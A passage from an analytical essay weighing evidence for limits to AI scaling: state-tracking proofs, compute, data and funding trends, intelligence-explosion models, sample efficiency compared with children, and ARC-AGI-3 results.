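| Swap C and D | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Tracking one coin as it is turned over repeatedly only requires counting the turns, which a single pass can do. With swaps, the order matters, and no known method finds the final arrangement in a constant number of parallel steps. Most complexity theorists think no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. *M²RNN* (2026) notes that following chess moves or evaluating a program is at least as hard. Under similar unproved assumptions, *Let Me Think!* (2025) argues that a single pass cannot determine whether two points in a network are connected.

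The theorem is less restrictive than it sounds because it is about inputs that grow without limit. Swaps can be combined in pairs, then the results combined in pairs, and so on, so 64,000 swaps take 16 rounds. Large models have around a hundred layers, so if each round takes only a few, a big enough transformer could in principle track 64,000 swaps in one pass. The proof would then rule out only much longer sequences.

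The limit goes away if the model may write down the arrangement after every swap, as in the table, because each new line depends only on the previous line and one swap. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows more generally that a transformer of fixed depth can simulate any circuit with T gates if it writes T steps, since its full depth is available again each time it reads back a written result. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a number of steps logarithmic in the input length adds little, while a number proportional to the length is enough to track the swaps. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a polynomial number of steps lets an idealised transformer compute everything an ordinary computer can in polynomial time, and unlimited steps let it compute everything that is computable. A model that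 can run code can track the swaps with a loop of a few lines instead of writing out the steps.

These results show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, a test with up to 64,000 changes to a set of variables. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash did well when each change set a variable to a stated value. When changes added to a variable's current value or swapped two variables, all four fell to chance at input lengths between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. This is a weakness in current models, at least when they work without a code interpreter.

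The paper also tested networks with a recurrent component, which updates a running memory as it reads. In theory, these can track any number of swaps among a fixed set of variables. Small ones trained directly on the task learned it perfectly at the trained lengths, and the best kept working at about ten times those lengths, while plain transformers never fully learned it. But after ordinary pretraining on text, networks with and without the recurrent component did no better than chance on swaps, so what a design can express was a poor guide to what it learned from text. A recurrent network trained by gradient descent would still belong to the current paradigm, so a firm limit on transformers would not necessarily limit the paradigm as a whole.

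### A measured ceiling

Other researchers look for ceilings experimentally. Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, tested two families of open models, OPT from 125 million to 30 billion parameters and Pythia from 70 million to 6.9 billion. On 250 mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, accuracy stayed at 19–20% at every size, below the 25% expected from guessing, while the loss on the same questions fell by 31%. In arithmetic, by contrast, accuracy rose from 2.4% to 31%.

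Marín interprets the flat line as a ceiling on knowledge-heavy tasks, but abstract algebra questions test more than knowledge. A score stuck just below chance could also mean that the models hardly engaged with the questions. For example, a model that always picked the same letter would score the same at any size. Another reason for doubt is that two of the OPT models score 50% and 44% on MMLU in another of the paper's experiments, probably on a much smaller sample. The models also grew mostly in parameters, not training data. Meta trained them on about 180 billion tokens, which is 6 tokens per parameter for the largest one tested, compared with the 20 recommended under the Chinchilla law.

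The result doesn't extend to frontier systems. Marín ran the tests in January 2024 on models that were already old, and he doesn't claim they apply to GPT-4 or Claude. Mohsin and colleagues cite a 16-point gain on MMLU between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so later models got past this ceiling, through better training as well as greater scale. Unlike the diagonal proofs, measurements like these describe real systems on ordinary questions, but a better model can make them out of date within months.

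### When a proof would matter

A proof can settle part of the dispute over scaling only if it meets three conditions. It must apply to the system as people deploy it, including the intermediate steps it writes out and the tools it uses. It must apply to typical cases, because a model that fails only on questions nobody asks is still useful. And it must not apply equally to humans, because a limit that humans share can't stop a machine from matching them.

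| Argument | Binds deployed systems? | Binds on typical cases? | Spares humans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal and halting proofs | Yes | Not shown | Not if human reasoning is computable |
| Majumdar's reliability ceiling | Yes, for a given input | Only where the input leaves the answer open | No |
| Compounding errors | Not if the system corrects itself | Yes, for long outputs | Not if they can't revise either |
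| Dong and colleagues' argument | Not proved | Not proved | No, people also get syllogisms wrong |
| One-pass limit on transformers | Not with enough written steps or a code tool | Not shown at ordinary lengths | No, people also need pen and paper |

A proof that met all three conditions would probably have to be about learning. The circuit results concern what a network could compute with ideal weights, but critics mostly complain about how much data and training it takes to find good ones. A theorem that gradient descent needs millions of examples to learn ordinary skills that people learn from ten would seriously undermine the current paradigm, but none of these papers proves anything like that.

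## The inputs that keep the trend going

A scaling law has no term for time. Performance rises from year to year only because developers keep adding compute and data and finding better algorithms. If one of these inputs grows more slowly, a trend drawn against the calendar should slow too, even if the scaling law still holds. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which the institute updated on 5 November 2026, gives current growth rates for compute, chips and training costs:

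| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train the leading language models | 5× |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× |
| Computing power per dollar spent on chips | 1.49× |

Training compute has grown mostly because developers have spent more on it. Spending 3.5 times as much on chips that provide 1.49 times as much compute per dollar gives about 5.2 times the compute. But the supply of new chips has grown only 2.5-fold a year. Training compute has grown faster than that supply because developers have run chips for longer and taken a larger share of them, and they can't keep increasing either indefinitely.

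### Compute, power and money

Epoch AI estimates that the length of the longest training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who starts later with better chips and methods can overtake them. On current trends, runs will reach that length around 2027, plausibly between 2025 and 2029. Unless developers then add chips faster, growth in training compute will fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year.

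The leading companies can still take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic together at 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI has been quadrupling its compute every year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. At those rates, a joint share of 20% doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow hardly any faster than chip production.

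Power and construction determine how quickly data centres can expand. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. The largest site's computing power would then grow a little over twofold a year, though developers can also spread a training run over several sites. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

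Money is probably the tightest constraint after 2027. Investment in AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. The big cloud companies have raised their investment by about 70% a year, which buys roughly 2.5 times as much computing power each year because chips also improve. To keep total computing power growing fourfold a year, they would have to raise investment about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, that means about $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, or around a sixth of today's world output. Epoch AI concludes that this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy, but it doesn't expect progress to stop abruptly. Even if spending stayed level, the stock of chips would keep growing for years and new chips would keep getting better.

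### Text and its substitutes

Developers can't order more human-written text as they can chips. Epoch AI estimates that about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text exist and that developers will use them up between 2026 and 2032, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work.

Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on 300 trillion tokens would have 15 trillion parameters and need about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations. That is 54 times the compute of xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run known to Epoch AI. If compute grows fivefold a year, developers would reach that scale roughly two and a half years after Grok 4's release in July 2025, or around the start of 2028. Developers who train small models on extra text would run out of text sooner, and those who put more of their compute into reinforcement learning would run out later. After the text runs out, the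 data term in Chinchilla's loss formula stops shrinking.

The simplest way to postpone running out of text is to train on the same text again. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes are almost as good as fresh text, and that further passes soon add very little. By the Chinchilla rule, four times the tokens is enough for 16 times the compute, which postpones the limit by less than two years at the current growth rate of compute.

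Developers can also train on synthetic data, which is text written by a model. A model might turn an encyclopedia article into questions and answers, or solve thousands of mathematics problems so that developers can keep the solutions that pass a check. Rewriting makes existing knowledge easier to learn, and checked solutions can teach new skills. But synthetic text can't supply missing facts about the world. If no document records how many people lived in a village in 1931, rewriting the village's history a thousand times won't recover the number. Errors in synthetic text also carry over to the model trained on it, unless something external, such as a proof checker, removes them.

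Reinforcement-learning environments postpone the limit in a different way. Each one has a task, a place to attempt it (such as a copy of a company's software) and a grader. A model can generate as many attempts as the developer can afford. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) write in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that filtering web text probably gives a one-time boost, whereas developers may be able to keep producing environments, partly with AI's help. Joel Becker of METR is more cautious in *Straight lines on graphs*. He writes that environments are too expensive to build for every kind of task and that skills learned in one carry over imperfectly to others, so companies concentrate on fields such as software, where the return is highest. Environments also can't provide a trustworthy grade where experts disagree about what good work is.

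A model can also explore an environment without a set task and learn from what happens. Induction Labs claims to have trained a model this way to predict how a computer terminal responds to commands. According to IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026), the model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on a test the company had held back, and the method reached up to five times more diverse situations. This is a company's claim about one narrow task. Exploration can supply data only on what the environment contains, and only as fast as the environment responds. A terminal responds immediately and at almost no cost, while a patient may take months to respond to a drug.

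### Better algorithms

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If developers need a third as much compute as a year ago, efficiency has tripled. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

Estimates of efficiency gains for recent models vary widely. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues put the gain in pretraining at threefold a year, and in 2026 Ho estimated tenfold for the whole process, including later training. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates 3.5-fold for the whole process, with a 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. Researchers usually calculate efficiency as whatever improvement compute doesn't explain, so any error in the compute figures ends up in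 the estimate, and companies have published little about their training compute since 2024. Some of the gain may also come from data. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that most algorithmic progress is better training data.

There is no obvious date by which researchers should run out of better algorithms, but they may need more compute to find and use them. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that pretraining efficiency had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If new algorithms help mainly at large scale, they would improve efficiency less once compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the gap may instead exist because researchers expected to have more compute and so looked for algorithms that suit large scale. In that case, researchers might find other kinds of improvement if compute became scarce.

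### How much a compute slowdown would delay progress

Whitfill and colleagues built a model of what happens if better algorithms depend entirely on compute. It predicts METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. The model has two equations:

H = F(A × C)

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × X^λ

H is the time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and X is the compute researchers use for experiments. F is some function, and k, β and λ are positive constants. The second equation gives how fast A increases, and dividing it by A gives the growth rate of A, k × X^λ / A^β. That rate can stay steady only if A^β grows as fast as X^λ, so in the long run A grows at λ/β times the rate of X. Slower growth in compute for experiments therefore leads to slower growth in algorithmic efficiency.

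Between 2019 and 2025, compute and time horizons both grew at constant rates. If F is a power law, as this suggests, and if training and experiments keep their shares of total compute, the model reduces to

growth rate of H = c × growth rate of total compute

where c is a constant. These are logarithmic rates, so halving the growth of compute means going from 5-fold a year to about 2.2-fold. The time horizon would then double every fourteen months instead of every seven.

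Whitfill and colleagues tested the assumption about F by comparing models of different sizes within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in horizons within each family and benchmark, or 95% after correcting for how efficiently Meta and Alibaba had divided compute between parameters and data. However, the lines flattened slightly at the top, and two families are weak evidence for a law.

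The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, which imply that compute growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones have longer delays because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. If the flattening in the test is real, the delays grow, and even a one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

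The model's weakest assumption is that only compute limits algorithmic progress. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. AI systems that do research could make a much larger difference, but the model excludes them. Becker later called the assumption perhaps overly aggressive, writing that some algorithmic progress may need no extra compute and that AI labour could outweigh the slowdown. He is now inclined to think that AI will reach remarkable milestones before a slowdown has time to matter.

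### AI labour as a new input

METR researchers expected in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that AI would automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours. By 2026, companies were spending heavily on this automation. An OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) reproduces shows the median researcher's daily use of AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Globaia reports that METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says AI systems are doing a growing share of development work but can't yet design their own successors unaided.

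AI labour differs from other inputs because progress increases its supply. Better models do more research, which leads to better algorithms and then better models. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this loop could overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a second loop, in which economic growth pays for more research. In its simple simulation, complete automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity, or growth without limit, within six years.

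Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, disagrees. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. His most striking evidence comes from OpenAI, where each researcher's token use grew 124-fold while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. If that relation followed a power law, doubling the experiments would take about 1,200 times the tokens. But experiments also need chips, so a chip shortage could produce the same figures even if the AI labour was very useful. Counting experiments also doesn't show whether researchers chose better ones.

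Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the loop would have to be. They measure model capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines results from many benchmarks, and their calculation has three steps:

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so 1% more effort yields about 1% more efficiency in the long run.
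2. A 1% gain in efficiency raises the ECI by about 0.065 points.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must increase research effort by at least 1%. A full point must therefore increase it by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold of 15% per point with the productivity gains that Anthropic's staff report. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still in doubt. Staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which works out to only 2–4% per point. The loop would then be 3.5 to 7 times too weak, which is much closer to Naam's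 estimate.

The result reverses if algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho estimated in 2026, while research effort still grows threefold, because the threshold then falls to about 7%, below the 9%. The benefit of each ECI point also appears to be rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current benefit. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

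Even a loop that passed the threshold could stall. If AI can improve only the part of training that accounts for half of the compute, making that part infinitely efficient would only double overall efficiency. Chips for experiments could also become a bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four companies to estimate how well labour can replace compute in research, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. AI might also speed up work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster, without finding the ideas that would improve everything else.

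### Many agents at once

A company could also run more copies of a model. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents working at the same time for 88 hours had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. In October, Naam argued that the number of agents a company ran doesn't show how much each one contributed.

Naam distinguishes speed from intelligence. A thousand agents can finish a thousand separate jobs sooner, but they may be little better than ten at solving one very hard problem. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion often assume that twice as many researchers produce at least twice as much research. Naam reads the clearest experiments with larger teams as showing logarithmic gains or worse. If gains are logarithmic, each doubling of the number of agents adds the same amount of output. If each doubling of software efficiency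 takes, say, 10% more research than the last, those additions soon fall short of what the next doubling requires. He concedes that the data are sparse and that better ways of dividing up problems could change the result.

Noah Smith, the economist who published both essays, doubts that the argument matters much while the underlying models keep improving so fast. His reply seems fair, since Naam's experiments hold the model fixed and Naam himself forecasts very rapid progress without an explosion. Epoch AI agrees with part of Naam's case. Standard growth models leave out how quickly researchers learn to use more effort at once, which makes the timing of any explosion hard to predict, but Epoch AI still thinks automated research will probably produce one. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), considers how long each trip around the loop takes. Growth could still be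 faster than exponential, but it can't become infinite unless that time shrinks rapidly towards zero, which is hard to imagine while each trip includes months of training.

### Shortage or inability

A slowdown caused by a shortage of inputs is evidence of a practical limit. Suppose that in 2030 time horizons double every fourteen months instead of every seven, and that compute growth has also halved. Whitfill and colleagues' model predicts this slowdown, even though each doubling of compute in the model still brings as much improvement as before. Neural networks would take longer to reach month-long tasks, but the slowdown wouldn't show that they can't do them. If compute, data and research effort had all kept growing at their old rates, the same slowdown would cast much more doubt on the method.

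## Learning from little data

Children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that developers use to train a language model. If models could learn from as little data, the finite stock of text would hardly matter. Some critics think the difference shows that gradient descent is the wrong way to learn, while others think the usual comparisons are unfair. The size of the difference depends heavily on what counts as data.

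### Counting words and miles

A child can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). Researchers use 100 million as a round figure for the words a child has heard by about age 13, which is roughly 133 million tokens at three quarters of a word per token. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists training sets of 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout.

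15 trillion ÷ 133 million ≈ 113,000

40 trillion ÷ 133 million ≈ 300,000

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* gives a smaller ratio of a model's training data to a child's, between 1,000 and 10,000, which fits the models of a few years earlier. Chinchilla was trained on about 10,500 times as many tokens as a child encounters.

A model needs some of those tokens for breadth, because covering more subjects takes more text however well the model learns. A frontier model can discuss Portuguese tax law and the documentation of obscure programming libraries, which no 13-year-old can do.

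The count also leaves out everything a child sees. The essay estimates that the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits a second, allowing for the overlap between them. By age 12, a child has been awake for 200 million seconds and has received 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits this way. Forty trillion tokens, at about 4 bits each, contain 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this measure, the child has had 15 times as much data as the model.

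Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, objected in the comments that people born blind, and even deafblind people, are about as capable as anyone else except where the missing sense matters directly. He thinks vision and hearing supply more than 99.5% of sensory data, though he hadn't checked the figure. That would leave a deafblind child with at most about 10¹³ bits, less than a tenth of what is in the text. The essay allows more for the other senses. But the observation about blind people doesn't depend on either estimate, and it makes the volume of sensory data a poor explanation. Experience could still matter for other reasons, since a deafblind child acts on the world and feels the results.

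The ratios for driving are larger but less informative. A teenager who practises for 30 hours at an average of 30 miles an hour covers 900 miles. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, or 220,000 times as many, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised system, or 11 million times as many. The companies don't necessarily train on all of these miles, though Waymo also trains on billions of simulated ones. A taxi company also needs its cars to drive better than a teenager with 30 hours of practice, because they drive unsupervised. Most importantly, the 900 miles leave out the 16 years the teenager has already spent watching the world.

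### Sutskever's argument

In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview Patel published on 25 November 2025, Ilya Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this the most fundamental problem. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, but even more so, because developers collect every competition problem in existence and then generate more.

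Sutskever accepts that evolution explains why people learn some skills from little data. Our ancestors needed to see, hear and move for hundreds of millions of years, so people may be born with much useful structure for these tasks. He recalls that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, although small children spend most of their time at home and see little variety.

Mathematics and programming are too recent for natural selection to have prepared people for them, yet people learn them reliably and from few examples. Sutskever concludes that humans have a better general way of learning than models do, in addition to any built-in knowledge. He grants that models already outperform the average person in these subjects, and his claim is only about how much practice it takes to learn them.

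The argument rules out an inherited talent for algebra, but not older abilities that algebra draws on, such as a sense of space and quantity or the habit of planning several steps ahead. Evolution could therefore still explain part of the difference. But the genome has little room for detailed knowledge. Its 3 billion base pairs hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, and only some of them concern the brain. Chinchilla's 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Whatever evolution supplied must be compact, which supports Sutskever's view, because a compact inheritance looks more like a learning method with a few innate drives than a store of facts.

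Sutskever believes that researchers can reproduce this ability in machines, and says he has ideas about how that he can't discuss in public. He also says that neurons may do more computation than people think, so matching them could take more compute than expected. He runs a company that is betting on a better method, so his confidence that one exists is weaker evidence than his argument.

### People don't start from scratch

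The main reply is that most comparisons are between an experienced human and a network with random weights. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes the teenage driver as fine-tuned on driving after roughly two decades of pretraining. Fine-tuning means training a capable model a little further on a narrow task, and language models also respond well to it. Through in-context learning, they can often learn an unfamiliar notation from a single example.

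The best evidence that prior knowledge helps people learn from little data is a 2018 experiment by Rachit Dubey and colleagues. They redrew a simple video game with ladders, spikes and keys so that players could no longer recognise the objects. People had finished the original in under two minutes, but needed more than 20 minutes once the main visual cues were gone. They explored almost at random, and many resorted to memorising moves. Most of the changes hardly affected a program that learned from scratch by seeking out novelty, because it had no prior knowledge of what the objects were for.

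Programs without human experience can also learn some games quickly. EfficientZero V2 learns a model of how a game responds to each action and then plans inside that model, so it learns more from each real move. After about two hours of play, it beat the human baseline on 15 of 26 Atari games. But in *Private Eye*, where rewards are rare and the player has to explore, it scored 100 points against about 70,000 for the human. Most of its failures were in games of this kind, where prior knowledge helps, such as knowing that keys open doors.

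Byrnes answered that the gap remains even when humans and algorithms get the same experience. No existing general learning algorithm can become a competent driver after the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, followed by 30 hours of practice in a real car. He argues that if this were possible, someone would have done it, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

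The essay's author conceded that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing, but gave about a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. A model that large would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's onboard computer, which may be why no company has tried. That possibility weakens Byrnes's inference from the fact that nobody has done it. But the estimate doesn't meet his challenge, because two years of driving is much more than 30 hours and the 60% is a guess.

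The reply is much weaker for language. The child's count of 100 million words starts at birth, so it already includes the pretraining, and the only extra data that could explain the gap are sensory. The essay's other main explanation is the brain's size. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If each synapse counts as a parameter, the brain is about 15 times the rumoured size of Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's largest models.

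Larger networks need less data to reach a given loss, but the effect looks much too small to close the gap with children. Under the Chinchilla law with its corrected constants, even an infinitely large network trained on 133 million tokens would have a loss of about 4.0, compared with 1.97 for Chinchilla itself. These losses correspond to average probabilities of 1.8% and 13.9% for the correct next token. The law comes from networks trained on far more text, so this is a long extrapolation, but it suggests that adding parameters to present networks would not enable them to learn from as little data as children do.

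### Experiments with a fixed amount of text

Another approach is to hold the data constant and see how much better a model can get. The BabyLM Challenge has done this every year since 2023. Participants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track, and the organisers test its grammar, language understanding and generalisation. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the standard tracks allow ten passes over the text but set no limit on compute. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the fourth round, which adds Dutch and Chinese.

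*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* describes a round with over 30 submissions in which the winning networks outperformed models trained on trillions of words. The winners used an improved version of BERT, a design that learns by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, so the gain came mostly from a better method. This is strong evidence that gradient descent can learn grammar from about as much language as a child encounters. We can infer much less from it about what commercial models do, because the tests don't include tasks such as writing software or explaining a contract.

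In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how low the loss can go when text is scarce but compute is unlimited. They used 200 million tokens of web text. The standard approach of repeating the text and enlarging the network helped until the network overfitted, meaning that it memorised the training text and predicted new text worse. The formula that Muennighoff's group fitted to repeated data in 2023 doesn't account for this, because they left out most of the runs that overfitted.

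Two old techniques, weight decay and ensembling, helped a great deal. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, which makes memorising harder. The best setting for the largest networks was about 30 times the usual one. Ensembling trains several networks on the same text from different random starting weights and averages their predictions. The standard recipe would need 3.75 times as much text to match the loss of an ensemble of five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each.

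The paper's headline figure of 5.17 is an extrapolation to an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large networks. The extrapolated figure for a single infinitely large network with the right weight decay is 2.29, which again suggests that size explains little of the gap between models and children. An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but Kim and colleagues trained one small network on text generated by an ensemble of eight, and the small network kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

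They also report a 17.5-fold saving in data for mathematics. Eight networks that continued their training on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three tests, while one network that used 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. But that network used its original developers' settings, which were far from ideal. Smaller batches and repeated passes alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%, so some of the saving comes from a weak baseline.

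Several groups have since extended this work:

- Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, save a copy of the network every two passes and train each copy partly to imitate the one before. They combine up to 128 copies, with weights chosen on text that none of them has seen.
- Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, train the network to predict the next token both from ordinary text and from text with random tokens hidden.
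- Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, have another model rewrite each document up to 32 times or insert explanations into it, and join the results into one long document.

| Study | Unique tokens | Data saved | Source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 2025 | 200 million | 3.75× measured, 5.17× extrapolated | Old techniques and much more compute |
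| Mandal and colleagues | 100 million | 12.9× | Up to 960 passes, used more cleverly |
| Xu and colleagues | 200–400 million | 1.3× | New training objective, with extra compute at each step |
| Kim and colleagues, 2026 | 200 million | 1.48× to 1.80× | Text from an outside model |

These factors can't be multiplied or ranked because their baselines differ. The 12.9 is relative to an ordinary training recipe, and an ensemble of eight networks with 256 passes in total had already reached about 10. Mandal and colleagues then reached about 12 with the same number of passes, so their new method contributed the smaller part of the saving. The method also needed less training to match that ensemble, taking 56 passes instead of 256.

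The factor of 1.3 comes on top of strong weight decay. Xu and colleagues also explain why diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, had seemed to need less data than ordinary models. Most of the apparent advantage came from poor tuning of the ordinary models. With the usual weight decay, diffusion models reached a loss of 3.60 and ordinary models 3.88, but with strong weight decay, diffusion models reached 3.48 and ordinary models 3.42. This is a reason to be cautious about other large factors reported in this field.

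Some of the gain from rewritten documents may come from the knowledge of the model that rewrote them, Llama 3.1 8B, which had learned from about 15 trillion tokens, or 75,000 times the text in the experiment. Kim and colleagues think this doesn't explain the whole gain. They get some support from synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, a method in which the rewriting model learns from the same text as the final one. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* reports that this method recovered up to about 60% of the benefit of having 20 times as much unique text, in models trained on up to a trillion tokens.

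In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) delay overfitting by altering the text on each pass, for example by replacing random tokens or having the network predict from right to left. They find that a network can then keep improving for hundreds of passes. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) considers a competing use of the same spare compute, which is to warm up the network on artificial data before training it on any real text.

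In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) let models look things up in their own training data while answering questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, this improved results about as much as a fivefold increase in pretraining compute. Pretraining had evidently failed to extract much of the information in the data. Looking it up improves exam results but doesn't make the learning itself more efficient.

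All these gains are small compared with the gap between models and children. If the best factor, 12.9, carried over to a model that now needs 15 trillion tokens, the model would still need 1.2 trillion, or about 8,700 times as many as a child gets. The method also uses about 74 times the compute to make up for the missing text, since 960 passes over 100 million tokens means processing 96 billion tokens, while one pass over 12.9 times as much fresh text would mean processing 1.3 billion. The extra compute isn't worthwhile while fresh text is available, which helps explain why developers have put so little effort into the method.

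### Picking up a new task

None of this measures how fast a finished model learns something unfamiliar. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, is the best-known attempt to measure this. It consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to find out what each control does, what the aim is and how to reach it. People can solve all the games.

The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people who play the game for the first time. For each level, the foundation divides the human number of actions by the system's number and squares the result. If a person needs 40 actions and the system needs 80, the system gets (40/80)², or 25%. If it needs 400, it gets 1%. A program that finds the solution by trying everything therefore scores almost nothing. Only actions in the game count, so a system can reason for any length of time between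 them without lowering its score.

When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September (ARC Prize Foundation, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). A system could score 62.7% by matching people on about five eighths of the levels and failing the rest or, because of the squaring, by finishing every level with 26% more actions than a person. A model that finished every level would score 0.50% if it took about 14 times as many actions as a person, but in practice such a low score usually means that the model finished very little.

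All these scores come from the foundation's standard harness, the program that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context (the material in its input). The model can therefore play with about as few actions as a person when software helps it handle a long session. The improvement from 62.7% needed no change in the weights, which suggests that much of the earlier shortfall came from poor record-keeping.

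The higher figure isn't evidence that Astra improved between two dates, and it isn't comparable with the scores of models that played without such help. It also doesn't establish where the ability came from. OpenAI may have trained Astra on thousands of similar games, which would make each new game less unfamiliar. Human players also bring the kind of knowledge that Dubey's group took away from its players. The foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra has reached general intelligence.

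Even so, the rise is hard to reconcile with the view that models can't learn an unfamiliar task from little experience. In six months, using the same general method, models went from almost no success to close to human efficiency on games designed to expose that weakness. However, the games are short and everything a player learns fits into the model's input, so the results may not carry over to learning that has to last for weeks.

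### What kind of limit this is

The evidence suggests that the gap in learning short new tasks can be closed. Developers largely closed it on one demanding test by training models further and adding software around them, without changing the basic method. Sutskever's complaint still applies in a narrower form, because a model could do well on such a test through either broad understanding or very broad preparation.

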